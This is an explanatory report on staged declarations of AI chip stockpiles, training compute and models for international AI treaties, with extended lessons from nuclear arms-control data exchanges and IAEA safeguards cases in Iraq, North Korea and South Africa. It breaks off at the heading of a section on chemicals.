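# Staged disclosure of training compute, chip stockpiles and model counts for AI governance

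## What would be declared, and why in stages

Under staged disclosure, states and the companies under their jurisdiction declare their artificial intelligence (AI) resources in an agreed sequence of steps, each more detailed than the last. A declaration is a formal statement, to another party or to an inspecting body, of what the declaring side holds or has done. An early declaration might give only a national total of AI chips. A later one might list the sites where the chips are kept, and a further step might give inspectors access to the records of individual training runs.

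Most of the thinking on this comes from researchers studying how rival governments, above all the United States and China, could one day agree on limits for the most capable AI systems. Neither side would trust such a limit without a way to check it, and checking has to start with an account of what each side has. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments might keep the ability to restrain advanced AI, suggests that the two countries begin by exchanging the locations of major data centres and updates on AI capabilities. Mauricio Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) sketches a much more demanding hypothetical treaty. States would give an international organisation the location, technical specifications and unique identifiers of their most advanced AI chips and of the machines that make them, and would keep this information current.

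### Chips, training compute and models

AI chips are processors specialised for training and running AI models. The usual reference chip is the H100, from the American company Nvidia. Operators connect thousands of chips into a cluster to work on one task. During training, software adjusts a model's internal numbers, called weights, using a vast body of text, images or other data. Each adjustment requires arithmetic operations, and the total number used to produce a model is its training compute. This is measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. When training ends, the weights are stored in a file, and anyone with that file and enough chips can run the model.

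Chips running for a time produce training compute, then, and training compute produces a model. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's research centre, give the relation as a product of four terms:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed × share of peak achieved × time

Peak speed is the manufacturer's figure for the most operations a chip can do per second, close to 10¹⁵ for an H100 working with 16-bit numbers. Real training is well below peak speed because chips wait for data from memory and for earlier steps of the calculation to finish. Erben and colleagues put it at 20 to 60% of peak. *Estimation*, a methods page from the research group Epoch AI, gives 30 to 50% as typical for large runs. The most advanced runs usually last two to four months.

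A cluster of 100,000 H100s, a size that xAI's Memphis cluster was the first to reach, in July 2024, would perform 10²⁰ FLOP per second at peak. At 40% of peak, it would perform roughly 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP in a 90-day training run (about 7.8 million seconds). Outsiders will usually know the percentage of peak least well. At 20%, the same cluster would perform 1.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days, and at 60% it would perform 4.7 × 10²⁶.

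The formula lets a reader of declarations check one figure against another. A declared stockpile (all the AI chips a party owns or controls, installed or in storage) limits how much training the party can have done with its own hardware. Those 100,000 chips, running all year at 40% of peak, yield about 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, and a party that reported more would have to explain where the extra computing came from. It is much harder to infer the stockpile from a declared training run, because a run of 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP could have used 50,000 chips for 180 days or 200,000 for 45. A large stockpile also does not imply a large training run, since the same chips serve customers and run experiments. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used about half of its computing in 2025 for research and training and half for running its products.

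Because chips differ in speed, a bare count of them can mislead, so analysts convert to H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* multiplies the number of chips by the ratio of their peak speed to an H100's. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, from January 2026, put the world's cumulative stock at more than 15 million H100-equivalents. Unless a treaty's declaration form fixed the number format, two parties could report peak speeds in good faith that differed by a factor of two, because chips typically run about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones. Epoch AI compares 8-bit speeds where the chip supports them, while the worked example above used 16-bit numbers.

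The form would also have to record who owns chips separately from who uses them. Epoch AI attributes rented chips to the cloud company that owns them, and OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs. If only owners declared, two of the largest AI developers would appear to have almost no chips. If both owners and users declared, adding their totals would count the same chips twice.

### What can be copied

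Much of the case for basing declarations on hardware rests on a physical difference between chips and data or algorithms. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) covers this difference at length. A chip has finite throughput, so nobody else can use the computing power that one party is using, and whoever holds the chip can shut others out, if necessary by unplugging it. But once someone has downloaded a dataset or an algorithm, they can pass it on at almost no cost, even if the original is deleted. Sastry and colleagues call this the "copy problem".

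Model weights are files, so copying them leaves the original in place, whereas moving a chip leaves an empty slot. Running one copy of a model also takes far less computing than training it did, so Sastry and colleagues judge that finding the computers on which copies run is extremely difficult. Nobody could keep a reliable tally of the copies, so a model count has to cover distinct models that meet an agreed definition, usually a threshold of training compute.

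A list of chip sites goes out of date because owners can move their chips. Developers can also rent capacity in another jurisdiction, which the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* includes among the weaknesses of checks that depend on where hardware is. Or they can pool chips at several sites, although communication between sites adds overhead. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) therefore treats a large set of scattered chips as one cluster if a single entity controls it.

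### Correctness and completeness

A declaration is correct if everything in it is true, and complete if it includes everything the party had to declare. Baker and colleagues require both, as does almost everyone who has written on the subject, but the two properties call for very different work.

Suppose a state declares three data centres, with 50,000, 30,000 and 20,000 H100s. Inspectors can go to each, count the chips and compare serial numbers with the list. The job is tedious, but it has an end. Now suppose the state also owns a fourth data centre, with another 20,000 chips, and has left it off the list. Every line of the declaration is true, and inspectors who check every line will find nothing wrong. To learn of the fourth site they need evidence from somewhere else, such as sellers' records of 120,000 chips delivered. Even that gap of 20,000 would not settle the matter, because the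 missing chips might be in transit, resold or scrapped. And if the state had bought them from smugglers, the sellers' records might show no gap at all. (Epoch AI's estimates of Chinese holdings leave out smuggled chips.)

Nuclear inspectors have also faced the difficulty of checking that a declaration is complete. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states use nuclear material only for peaceful purposes. Richard Hooper, a former director at the agency, recalled in the bulletin of the IAEA (2003) that its methods worked well for declared material but, into the early 1990s, had limited ability to show whether states had left anything out. The discovery of a secret weapons programme in Iraq forced a change. In Hooper's view, inspectors cannot check completeness effectively without a high level of co-operation from the state concerned. That is an awkward condition for an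 agreement between rivals. The IAEA (2022), in its *Safeguards Glossary*, accepts that absolute assurance is not possible and aims for "credible assurances".

The same glossary defines undeclared material as material that a state was required to declare and did not. So whether a declaration is complete depends on what the rules require. If an AI agreement covered only clusters of more than 10,000 chips, a state could leave out several clusters of 5,000 and its declaration would still be complete. Baker and colleagues worry about a related case, in which a modest hidden stock and a modest unreported use of known chips add up to a serious violation. They suggest leaving a margin, for instance by setting the threshold for each check at half the amount that matters overall.

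A party can omit chips from its declaration, or omit what it did with chips that everyone knows about. Suppose the owner of the cluster of 100,000 H100s declares one training run of 90 days. The other 275 days of the year leave time for three more runs of the same size. The chips may have been serving customers or standing idle instead, but even a perfect count of the hardware cannot show which. Baker and colleagues note that a party bent on cheating will choose the route on which it is least likely to be caught, so the whole system is about as strong as its weakest check. Counting every chip in a country is therefore of little use if nobody can account for how the chips were used.

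### Who receives a declaration

The same figures mean different things in different hands, and proposals do not always make clear whose hands they have in mind.

A company can declare to its own government, as the European Union's AI Act already requires for the largest models. A regulator has legal powers over the company and can ask for the documents that support a declared number. Even so, Erben and colleagues find that a developer might understate its training compute or never report the model at all.

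A rival state that receives a declaration has no such powers, but it does have satellites and spies. It will compare the declaration with its own intelligence, and will normally expect a declaration of the same kind in return.

An international body could require everybody to use the same form and, in principle, could hold detailed records without giving them to every member. Under the system that the UN Scientific Advisory Board describes, developers would notify their host government or a designated international body before training a highly capable model. Companies that rent out computing power would verify that notice before giving the developers access.

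The remaining audience is the public. OpenAI has published its computing capacity in terms of electrical power: about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. According to Epoch AI, no other leading developer has directly disclosed its capacity over time. Converting power into chips still gives only a rough figure. Epoch AI's central estimate for OpenAI at the end of 2025 is 1.7 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 1.25 to 2.2 million. The range for Google DeepMind is wider, at 1.0 to 2.5 million, because outsiders must also guess how Google divides its chips between the laboratory and its other businesses. A public total in gigawatts is better than none, but it would be a poor basis for a treaty limit.

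These audiences also depend on one another. A government that declares a national total to a rival will have compiled it largely from company reports. If the total turns out to be false, the rival has to work out whether a company misled its government or the government knowingly declared a false figure. Baker and colleagues list this among the unsolved problems of any international agreement.

### Why in stages

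One reason to declare items in stages rather than all at once is that they differ greatly in sensitivity. Declarations about chip use, as Baker and colleagues conceive them, would include model weights and training code, which are an AI company's core property. Inspectors would need technology that lets them test this material without taking it away. Declarations about chip ownership are less useful to a competitor. They might help an enemy choose military targets, but the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were despite a similar risk. It makes sense to begin with chips and add training runs later, when the parties have settled how much each can safely reveal.

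Another reason for stages is that better checks do not exist yet. The UN Scientific Advisory Board estimates that checks built into chips would take a few years to develop and to install on enough of the world's hardware. It concludes that an incremental approach would have to start with something simpler, such as self-reporting or audit trails that are hard to falsify.

The political argument for stages is less clear-cut. *The Closing Window* presents early exchanges as groundwork for a later system of checks, but also as useful in themselves because they help each government judge whether its rival is close to building something catastrophically dangerous. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) outlines a possible path from a joint American and Chinese declaration to wider participation, informed by how transparency measures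 developed in other fields. The draft presents this path as a hypothetical scenario and expressly not a recommendation, which seems appropriately cautious.

Early declarations also create a record that later ones can be checked against. Suppose a state declares a total of 1,000,000 H100-equivalents one year. The next year it reports having bought 250,000 more and scrapped none, but the sites it lists add up to only 1,150,000. The state then has to explain the missing 100,000. A state that lies must keep its figures consistent across years and levels of detail, which gets harder with each new stage.

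The record is much less useful for catching a state that understated its holdings from the start and kept the same chips hidden, because every later declaration would be consistent with the first. Hooper describes how nuclear inspectors used to assume tacitly that a state's initial report was complete, a habit the IAEA began to abandon only in 1991. An opening total for AI chips would deserve suspicion until someone had compared it with figures that did not come from the declaring state.

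## How weapons treaties exchanged data in steps

With nuclear missiles, independent figures came before official ones. In 1972, at the end of the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I), the United States and the Soviet Union capped their long-range missile launchers and missile defences. Each side checked the other by national technical means, which are a state's own satellites, radars and other ways of observing from outside. According to Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I*, much research had gone into finding methods that needed no access to foreign territory. The Soviet Union had rejected inspections for fear of espionage, as Mauricio Baker notes in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*. Both governments promised not to interfere with the other's observation or deliberately hide weapons from it.

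### SALT II and its table of totals

The second SALT treaty, signed in June 1979, came with an agreed data base, a ten-line table of national totals that did not list individual bases. According to the copy in the Federation of American Scientists (1979) archive, the United States had 1,054 launchers for intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), 656 for submarine missiles and 574 heavy bombers on 1 November 1978, a total of 2,284. The Soviet figures were 1,398, 950 and 156, a total of 2,504. The Soviet Union was therefore declaring 104 more than the treaty's initial ceiling of 2,400 and would have had to scrap the excess.

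The parties were to update the table at each session of their joint commission. American officials neither needed these numbers for verification nor relied on them. According to a treaty history also kept by the Federation of American Scientists, the numbers were meant to ensure that both sides applied the definitions in the same way. Two governments that had never compared their definitions of an AI chip could begin with a declaration for this limited purpose. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, President Carter asked the Senate to delay its vote on the treaty. The United States never ratified it, so the schedule of updates never became binding.

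### Sites, coordinates and dimensions

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 required the United States and the Soviet Union to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. National totals were no longer enough, because inspectors had to know which sites to visit. Less than a month before the planned signing, officials told the Los Angeles Times (1987) that work on verification had stalled for lack of more detailed data on the Soviet missiles.

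When the governments exchanged data, each listed the missiles, launchers and support equipment at every site, with the site's coordinates in degrees, minutes and seconds and a diagram of the area open to inspection. Each also supplied photographs and the length, diameter and weight of each type of missile. According to an account in the Federation of American Scientists archive, the United States declared 2,332 items at 31 sites on 1 June 1988, and the Soviet Union declared 5,439 items at 130 sites.

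Figures for single sites are much easier to disprove than a national total. Baker gives the example of Russia reporting its ICBMs. To disprove a national total, an opponent would have to know about many of the bases, but if Russia gives a figure for each base, visiting one may be enough.

Inspectors checked the declared INF figures in July and August 1988. American teams carried out 114 inspections covering 129 Soviet sites and began permanent monitoring of the missile assembly plant in Votkinsk. Soviet teams carried out 31 inspections. Together, the two sides' teams saw 7,681 of the declared items, according to another chapter of the same Federation of American Scientists account. One team from each side also independently measured the other's missiles and launchers. These measurements mattered because inspectors could look only into containers and structures big enough to hold a banned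 item, so a state that exaggerated the length of its missiles would have kept inspectors out of some of its sheds.

Each side could then make short-notice inspections, up to 20 a year at first, then 15, then 10. Including visits to watch missiles being destroyed, the United States carried out 851 inspections in 13 years, and the Soviet Union and its successors carried out 540, according to the State Department's *Fact Sheet* (2001).

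The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE), which the members of NATO and the Warsaw Pact signed in 1990, extended this kind of declaration to tanks, armoured vehicles, artillery, combat aircraft and attack helicopters. Each state reported its holdings every year, broken down by unit and location, and the others could inspect them. The treaty covered Europe only as far as the Urals. Before signing, the Soviet Union moved large numbers of tanks and guns east of the Urals, where it did not have to declare them. If an AI agreement covered only the chips on a state's own territory, the state could likewise move them abroad, and chips are much easier to ship than tanks. Russia stopped taking part in the CFE Treaty in 2007 and withdrew in 2023.

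START I, the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty of 1991, required site-by-site declarations of long-range weapons, for which SALT had given only totals. The opening data described the forces of September 1990, and the parties were to update them 30 days after the treaty took effect, according to a summary kept by the Federation of American Scientists (1991). The parties then exchanged new totals every six months. Between these exchanges, each side had five days to report any change, with the date, place and type of weapon, under a protocol in the Federation's archive. Reports on mobile missiles also had to include each missile's individual identifier. Inspectors planned to check the opening data at 65 sites in the former Soviet Union and 38 in the United States. After that, each side could make 28 short-notice inspections a year.

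### Rules for counting what nobody can see

Satellite photographs can show a missile silo but not how many warheads the missile inside carries. The SALT II negotiators therefore counted missiles by type. If either side had ever tested a type with several independently aimed warheads, every missile of that type counted as a multiple-warhead missile, even if it carried only one. They applied the same rule to launchers.

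Other rules made weapons distinguishable from the outside. The Soviet Union had 31 Myasishchev bombers that it used as tankers. The *Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* (SALT II, 1979; Federation of American Scientists copy) gave it six months to add visible features showing that these planes could no longer serve as bombers. The negotiators banned one Soviet missile, the SS-16, largely because it seemed to share parts with a shorter-range missile and observers would have struggled to tell the two apart.

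START I applied the type rule to warheads. The parties agreed on a number of warheads for each existing type of missile, and a new type counted as carrying the most warheads it had ever carried in a test flight. Inspectors only had to check whether a missile carried more than its type's number. Even this check could cause problems, because the host could cover the warheads to protect their design, and a roomy cover might hide an extra one. A Defense Department inspection document shows that, after a demonstration at a Russian base in 2006, inspectors took additional measurements of the cover on one missile, the SS-25.

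START I's rule of assigning a fixed number of warheads to each type of missile or bomber was easy to check, but it overstated how many were deployed. In July 2009 the United States declared more than 5,900 warheads under the treaty, while the Pentagon put the actual number below 2,200, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START* (2010). New START, which took effect in February 2011, limited the warheads actually on the missiles, though it still counted every heavy bomber as one warhead, whatever its load. The American figure in the first exchange under the new rules was 1,800, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *START Counting*. Almost all of the drop from the 2009 figure came from the change in counting rules.

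The drafters of an AI treaty would face a similar choice. They could count every chip at its peak speed, which is simple but overstates how fast it runs in training. Or they could count the computation the chips actually performed, which is a more relevant measure but would require someone to look inside the data centre.

### One missile, from the list to the count

New START limited the United States and Russia each to 700 deployed missiles and bombers and 1,550 deployed warheads. The two countries first exchanged data within 45 days of the treaty taking effect, then updated the data every six months.

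Suppose Russia declares 40 deployed ICBMs at a base. Each has a unique identifier, and Russia lists missile 017 as carrying three warheads. Russia then moves another missile, 023, to a storage site. It has to notify the United States on a form whose text the Defense Department publishes. Russia enters the type of missile, the name and coordinates of the base, the identifier 023, a change of minus one, a new total of 39 and the date. Missile 023 has to reappear in the figures for the storage site.

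Some weeks later, American inspectors arrive at short notice for a Type One inspection. They may choose one missile, and they pick 017. The Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* explains that the Russian crew covers the warheads but must leave it clear how many there are. The inspectors read the identifier and count three covered objects, which matches the list. Under a treaty annex published by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, they may also read the identifiers of spare missiles at the base. If they found 023 in a shed there, or a missile whose number was not on any list, Russia would have to explain the discrepancy.

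A single count confirms only one missile, but Russia cannot know in advance which one. Each side could make ten Type One inspections a year. If one missile in eight across the whole force carried more warheads than declared, and inspectors chose at random each time, they would have about a 74% chance (1 − (7/8)¹⁰) of finding at least one overloaded missile within a year. Each side could make eight more inspections a year at places that held only non-deployed weapons. The treaty allowed fewer inspections than START I, but the Union of Concerned Scientists pointed out that Russia had only 35 sites left to inspect, compared with around 70 before, so the checks were not necessarily weaker.

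Inspectors went only to declared sites, so none of these visits could find missiles at secret bases. The parties relied on satellites and spies to find them.

The two sides used the system heavily while it lasted. They carried out 328 inspections, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *First New START Data After Extension Shows Compliance*. That is close to the maximum allowed for the nine years in which inspections took place. By April 2022 they had also exchanged 23,609 notifications, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Adhering to New Start Despite War*.

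### How the exchange stopped

Inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the COVID-19 pandemic and never resumed. In August 2022, six months after invading Ukraine, Russia closed its sites to inspectors. According to *FACTBOX* (2026), from the Russian state news agency TASS, the official reason was that Western sanctions prevented Russian inspectors from flying to the United States, getting transit visas and paying for services, so only the American side could inspect. In February 2023 President Putin suspended Russia's participation, and Russia did not send the data due in March. The United States responded by withholding its own six-monthly data, notifications and missile-test data, and by refusing inspections, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New START Treaty*.

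Both governments said that they would keep to the limits. But New START limited actual warheads, which satellites cannot count. The cruder SALT rules assumed that each visible launcher held as much as its type could carry, so they would have been much easier to verify without inspectors. If drafters choose the more accurate counting rule for AI, it may likewise become useless when inspectors have to leave.

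Russia also had an older complaint, which it raised even in a letter to the US Congress, that it could not verify that converted US launchers were unable to return to nuclear use. The treaty did not require conversions to be irreversible, as the Federation of American Scientists' *Despite Obfuscations, New START Data Shows Continued Value Of Treaty* notes. The same dispute could arise over chips that a company says it has set aside for serving customers, since those chips could go back to training.

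New START expired on 5 February 2026, leaving the two largest nuclear arsenals without agreed limits for the first time in more than 50 years. The Los Angeles Times' *A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends* (2026) reports that Putin had offered to observe the treaty's limits for another year, but President Trump did not commit to this and wanted China included in any new agreement. In late September the Kremlin was still complaining that talks on a replacement should have begun "yesterday", according to DeCamp's *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’* (2026).

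### What the nuclear record suggests for AI

Baker's study covers three kinds of nuclear agreement. Non-proliferation treaties commit states without nuclear weapons not to acquire them, and international inspectors check those states' accounts of their nuclear material. American–Soviet and American–Russian treaties limit missiles, bombers and warheads. Test bans depend on sensors that detect distant explosions. For each kind, Baker asks how often serious cheating went undetected. The study was written before Russia's suspension of New START's data exchange had ended.

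The strongest system of each kind has had no known major failures, and it detected the few serious violations that states are known to have attempted. Under weaker, earlier systems, nuclear inspectors missed secret programmes in Iraq, Libya, Syria and Iran. Baker finds only one allegation of serious secret cheating by a government under INF, START I and New START combined. Twenty-six years after the INF Treaty took effect, the United States accused Russia of developing and testing a banned missile, and it later withdrew from the treaty.

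This record is good, but the evidence is limited. As far as anyone knows, neither Washington nor Moscow ever tried to keep far more long-range weapons than it was allowed, and Baker says the bilateral systems are untested in this sense. The systems may have deterred cheating, or the two governments may have had little interest in it. The record would also omit any secret programmes that succeeded, although Baker thinks there cannot have been many, because states usually want others to know about weapons meant to deter them.

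Baker concludes from this history that states could reduce the foreseeable difficulties of verifying AI training on thousands of specialised chips to a level they managed in the nuclear case, if they made two preparations. They would have to develop secure, affordable ways of checking the chips without exposing users' secrets. They would also have to set up an early, incomplete system of checks, with legal powers and precedents that let them close its gaps quickly once the political will appeared.

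The history of the treaties helps most with the second preparation. All the strongest nuclear verification systems followed weaker ones, and Washington and Moscow accepted inspections of intermediate-range missiles before they accepted them for the long-range missiles that mattered more. Much still depends on the first preparation, however, because an INF inspector could do most of the job by counting and using a tape measure, and no comparably simple tool can show what a chip has been computing.

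Wilfred Wan's group at Uppsala University has tried to put numbers on how demanding such systems are. In work that came out of a two-day event in April 2026, Wan, Miars and colleagues, in *Trust but Quantify*, scored 31 arms-control agreements from 0 to 100. The score combines six features:

- the number of verification mechanisms
- how deep inspectors' access goes
- whether the inspectors are independent of the parties
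- whether inspections are automatic or can be delayed or refused
- provisions on national technical means
- how many phases of a weapon's life the checks cover

The first two features carry the most weight. START I scores highest at 58.7, followed by New START at 56.8 and the INF Treaty at 53.7. The Biological Weapons Convention, which has no negotiated verification protocol, scores 18.8. Agreements on high-risk weapons average 14 points more than those on low-risk weapons, with many exceptions. Wan and colleagues attribute the high scores to political symmetry, because two rivals of similar strength could each demand strict checks and had equal reason to do so. Agreements among many states tend to have weaker checks, even when the weapons are just as dangerous.

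The ranking depends on weights that the researchers chose, though their online tool lets users change them. It also rates an agreement's provisions rather than how they were carried out, so New START's score does not reflect the lack of inspections in its last six years. Still, if the finding about symmetry holds, a strict exchange of AI data between the United States and China is more plausible than an equally strict one among dozens of states. Wan and colleagues expect reporting duties and checks triggered by particular events to transfer to AI more easily than deep access to systems and training data.

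### Where missiles and chips differ

New START allowed the two sides a combined 1,400 deployed missiles and bombers, whereas a single cluster can hold 100,000 chips, about 70 times as many. Inspectors can manage the larger number by checking a random sample of chips against a list, much as they checked one missile at a base. Small errors also matter less with chips, because a dozen hidden chips are of little use for training an advanced model, while one hidden missile can destroy a city. An AI inspector could therefore tolerate a larger margin of error than a nuclear inspector could.

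The treaties used lengths, diameters and visible features to distinguish missile types, and a missile's type indicated its purpose. A chip's type does not indicate its use, so rules about outward appearance, which solved many problems for SALT, offer little help with chips. A treaty could require chips to have identifiers like those on New START's missiles, but an identifier would show only which chip it is, not how the chip is used.

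The most serious difference between missiles and AI computing capacity may be how fast they are built. Neither side's declared number of ICBM launchers changed between November 1978 and June 1979, while OpenAI's computing capacity roughly tripled during 2025. At that rate, a figure six months old would understate current capacity by more than 40%. New START's half-yearly updates would therefore be too slow for AI, and an interruption like the one that began in 2023 would make the last declaration useless within a year or so.

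Governments own their missiles and can order an officer to open a silo, while most of the chips relevant to AI governance belong to companies with customers to serve. States have opened privately owned civilian nuclear plants to inspectors, so this difference is one of degree.

Under the INF Treaty, inspectors also watched the other side destroy its missiles, so they knew those missiles were gone. An agreement on AI models could not easily provide the same assurance, because inspectors who watched a company delete a model's file would still not know whether another copy existed.

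## How inspectors tested declarations of materials and industry

Uranium and industrial chemicals resemble AI chips more closely than missiles do, because civilian industry and weapons programmes use the same materials. Inspectors need to establish whether a state has more uranium somewhere else, since finding it at a power station is not a sign of wrongdoing.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has the longest experience of testing such declarations. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which took effect in 1970, states without nuclear weapons accept the agency's checks, known as safeguards, on all their nuclear material. In 2025 the agency carried out nearly 3,000 field verifications, checked more than 24,000 seals and acquired more than 2,800 commercial satellite images, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience,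 shared responsibility* (2026).

### Accounting for nuclear material

The process starts with an initial report, in which the state lists its nuclear material and the facilities that hold it. The state and the agency then divide the facilities into material balance areas. Each area is a plant, or part of one, where operators can measure everything that enters and leaves. Operators record these movements and periodically measure the whole stock. The state reports the results on three forms, which appear in the IAEA's *Report Forms and Explanations for Their Use* (2001). One gives changes in stock, another lists the physical inventory, and the third draws up the balance:

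material unaccounted for = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock

Suppose a plant starts the year with 500 kg of uranium, receives 1,200 kg and ships 1,150 kg. It should have 550 kg left. If the operator measures only 546 kg, 4 kg is unaccounted for.

Inspectors compare the state's reports with the plant's own books, count containers and measure a random sample of them. Seals and cameras spare them from measuring everything again on the next visit.

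Some difference is normal, because scales are imperfect and material sticks to the inside of pipes. If the combined measurement error at this plant is typically about 3 kg, a gap of 4 kg means little. If it is typically 0.5 kg, the operator has to explain the gap, and inspectors will check the instruments, look for residues and compare shipping records with the recipient's. The method gets weaker as plants get larger. The IAEA treats 8 kg of plutonium as roughly enough for one bomb. A plant that handled 8,000 kg a year and measured it to within 1% could lose 80 kg, ten times that amount, within the margin of error.

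When the agency cannot resolve a question in the usual way, it can request a special inspection, with access to more places and information. If the state refuses, the agency's Board of Governors, made up of 35 member states, can demand access and report the matter to the UN Security Council. Under the model agreement of 1972, the inspectors' task includes detecting the diversion of material "for purposes unknown", so they do not have to prove that anyone is building a bomb. An AI agreement could usefully include the same phrase, because inspectors will find it much easier to show that chips are missing than to show what those chips have computed.

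In *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)* (2010), a history written for the US Department of Energy, Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and colleagues report no significant diversion of declared material under a Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty agreement. The failures involved what states had left out of their declarations.

### Iraq's neighbouring buildings

Inspectors regularly visited the three facilities Iraq had declared at its Tuwaitha research centre, which were two research reactors and a fuel laboratory. After the Gulf War of 1991, the Security Council gave the inspectors much wider powers, and they discovered that Iraqi scientists had used other buildings at the site to separate plutonium, convert uranium into forms suitable for enrichment, and enrich some of it with electromagnets. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the isotope used in bombs.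 Iraq also had larger secret plants elsewhere, some unfinished.

Much of this exploited gaps in the rules. On routine visits, inspectors could go only to agreed points inside declared facilities, so they could not check neighboring buildings. Full accounting began only once uranium was pure enough to be made into fuel or enriched. Iraq produced more than 100 tons of less refined uranium from its own ore and fed it to a secret conversion plant, and the agency received no figures. A state also did not have to describe a new facility until 180 days before bringing nuclear material into it. Several of Iraq's largest plants had not reached that point, so Iraq did not yet have a firm obligation to disclose them.

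In the year before the war, some other governments were tracking and intercepting Iraqi purchases for gas centrifuges, which enrich uranium, but they did not share this evidence with the agency. At least one government already suspected a site called Tarmiya. When the first post-war team set out, officials told it to look for centrifuges there, but the plant enriched uranium with electromagnets. Rosenthal and colleagues doubt that the agency could have acted on the tip a year earlier, because a special inspection would have required much stronger evidence.

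### North Korea's 100 grams

North Korea's safeguards agreement took effect in April 1992. The country's initial declaration listed a small reactor at Yongbyon and a "radiochemical laboratory", which was actually a large plant for extracting plutonium from used reactor fuel. North Korean officials told inspectors that the plant had separated less than 100 grams of plutonium, in one operation, from a few dozen damaged fuel elements.

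Inspectors took plutonium samples and wiped surfaces inside the plant's sealed work chambers. Such samples can show when plutonium was purified, because freshly purified plutonium contains almost no americium, which then builds up at a known rate as some of the plutonium decays. The results suggested that the plant had purified plutonium several times, so North Korea had probably separated more than it admitted.

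The United States then gave the agency satellite images of two undeclared structures near the plant. The structures looked like disguised stores of radioactive waste, and the waste could have shown how much plutonium the plant had produced. North Korea called them military sites and refused access. In 1993 the agency formally requested a special inspection, and the Board demanded that North Korea allow it within three months. North Korea refused again and threatened to leave the NPT. The Board reported North Korea to the Security Council, which also failed to change the country's position.

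The agency showed under the old rules that the declaration was false, but its inspectors still could not say how much plutonium was missing.

### South Africa's old records

South Africa's agreement took effect in September 1991, after the country had run uranium enrichment plants for years without full international checks. The agency's member states asked it to verify that the country's initial declaration was complete, so inspectors had to reconstruct about 15 years of production.

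They started with the uranium-235. An enrichment plant only redistributes it, so over time:

uranium-235 in the feed = uranium-235 in the enriched product + uranium-235 in the depleted leftovers

Natural uranium is about 0.71% uranium-235, so 100 tonnes of feed contains roughly 710 kg. If an enrichment plant makes highly enriched uranium, nearly all the tonnage comes out as depleted uranium. An error of 0.01 percentage points in measuring the uranium-235 content of this material shifts the balance by about 10 kg. The IAEA regards 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as roughly enough for a bomb. South African managers had measured the valuable enriched product carefully but the depleted uranium less so, because it was worth little. The IAEA report *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (1992) described apparent discrepancies in the balances for both enrichment plants.

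Inspectors compared South Africa's declaration with other evidence, including transfer records, operating logs and electricity use. The rules required the country to keep records for only five years, but many went back to the mid-1970s. Without these older records, the agency could not have assessed whether the declaration was complete, according to a training transcript from PNNL, an American national laboratory.

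In September 1992 the agency reported "no evidence" that the declared inventory or the list of facilities was incomplete. Its team had visited a military range at Vastrap in the Kalahari Desert, where it saw a workshop with a large concrete ramp. The concrete covered a shaft dug for a nuclear test. Six months after that report, President F. W. de Klerk announced that South Africa had built nuclear weapons and dismantled them before joining the NPT.

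The declaration may still have been legally complete. South Africa had melted down the uranium from its six bombs and returned it to the civilian authority ten days before the agreement took effect. The initial report covered nuclear material rather than past weapons work, and Rosenthal and colleagues say South Africa arguably had no duty to mention the programme. They also say the inspectors had some influence on the eventual announcement, because the agency had pressed for explanations of Vastrap, another suspicious building and the discrepancies in the accounts.

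After the announcement, inspectors went through many thousands of records and technical reports. The IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993) reports that new information, including on chemical losses, greatly reduced the discrepancy at the plant that had made the bomb uranium. The agency concluded that the declared amount was consistent with what the plant could have produced. However, it could not trace how much natural and depleted uranium went into the weapons programme, because staff regarded it as ordinary metal and had not recorded the amounts.

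An AI developer could likewise lose the evidence for an honest declaration because nobody saw a reason to keep old training logs. South Africa's experience suggests requiring companies to preserve such records well before anyone agrees on who may read them.

### What states had to declare after 1997

The IAEA's Board tightened some rules quickly, including those on reporting the designs of new plants. Other changes needed new legal authority, so in May 1997 the Board approved the Model Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement that each state can choose to accept.

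States that accept the protocol declare much more of their nuclear industry, from uranium mines to waste. They also report some research that involves no nuclear material, the manufacture of certain equipment such as enrichment components, and exports of specialised nuclear goods. Export reports are particularly useful because one state supplies them about another. Inspectors can enter every building on a declared site and can ask to visit other places when information conflicts. They can also collect environmental samples outside declared facilities.

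The negotiators left gaps to limit the burden on industry. States do not have to report routinely on dual-use equipment, which has nuclear and other uses. The agency had proposed reporting and verifying imports and exports, but the final text requires routine reports only of exports and does not require systematic checks on them.

By June 2025, 144 of the 191 states with safeguards agreements had additional protocols in force, according to the IAEA (2025). Even with a protocol, assurance is hard to obtain. Of the 137 states that had both a protocol and a comprehensive agreement in 2024, the IAEA could conclude for only 75 that all nuclear material remained in peaceful use. For 61 others, it could conclude this only about the material they had declared.

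### Chemicals in tiers

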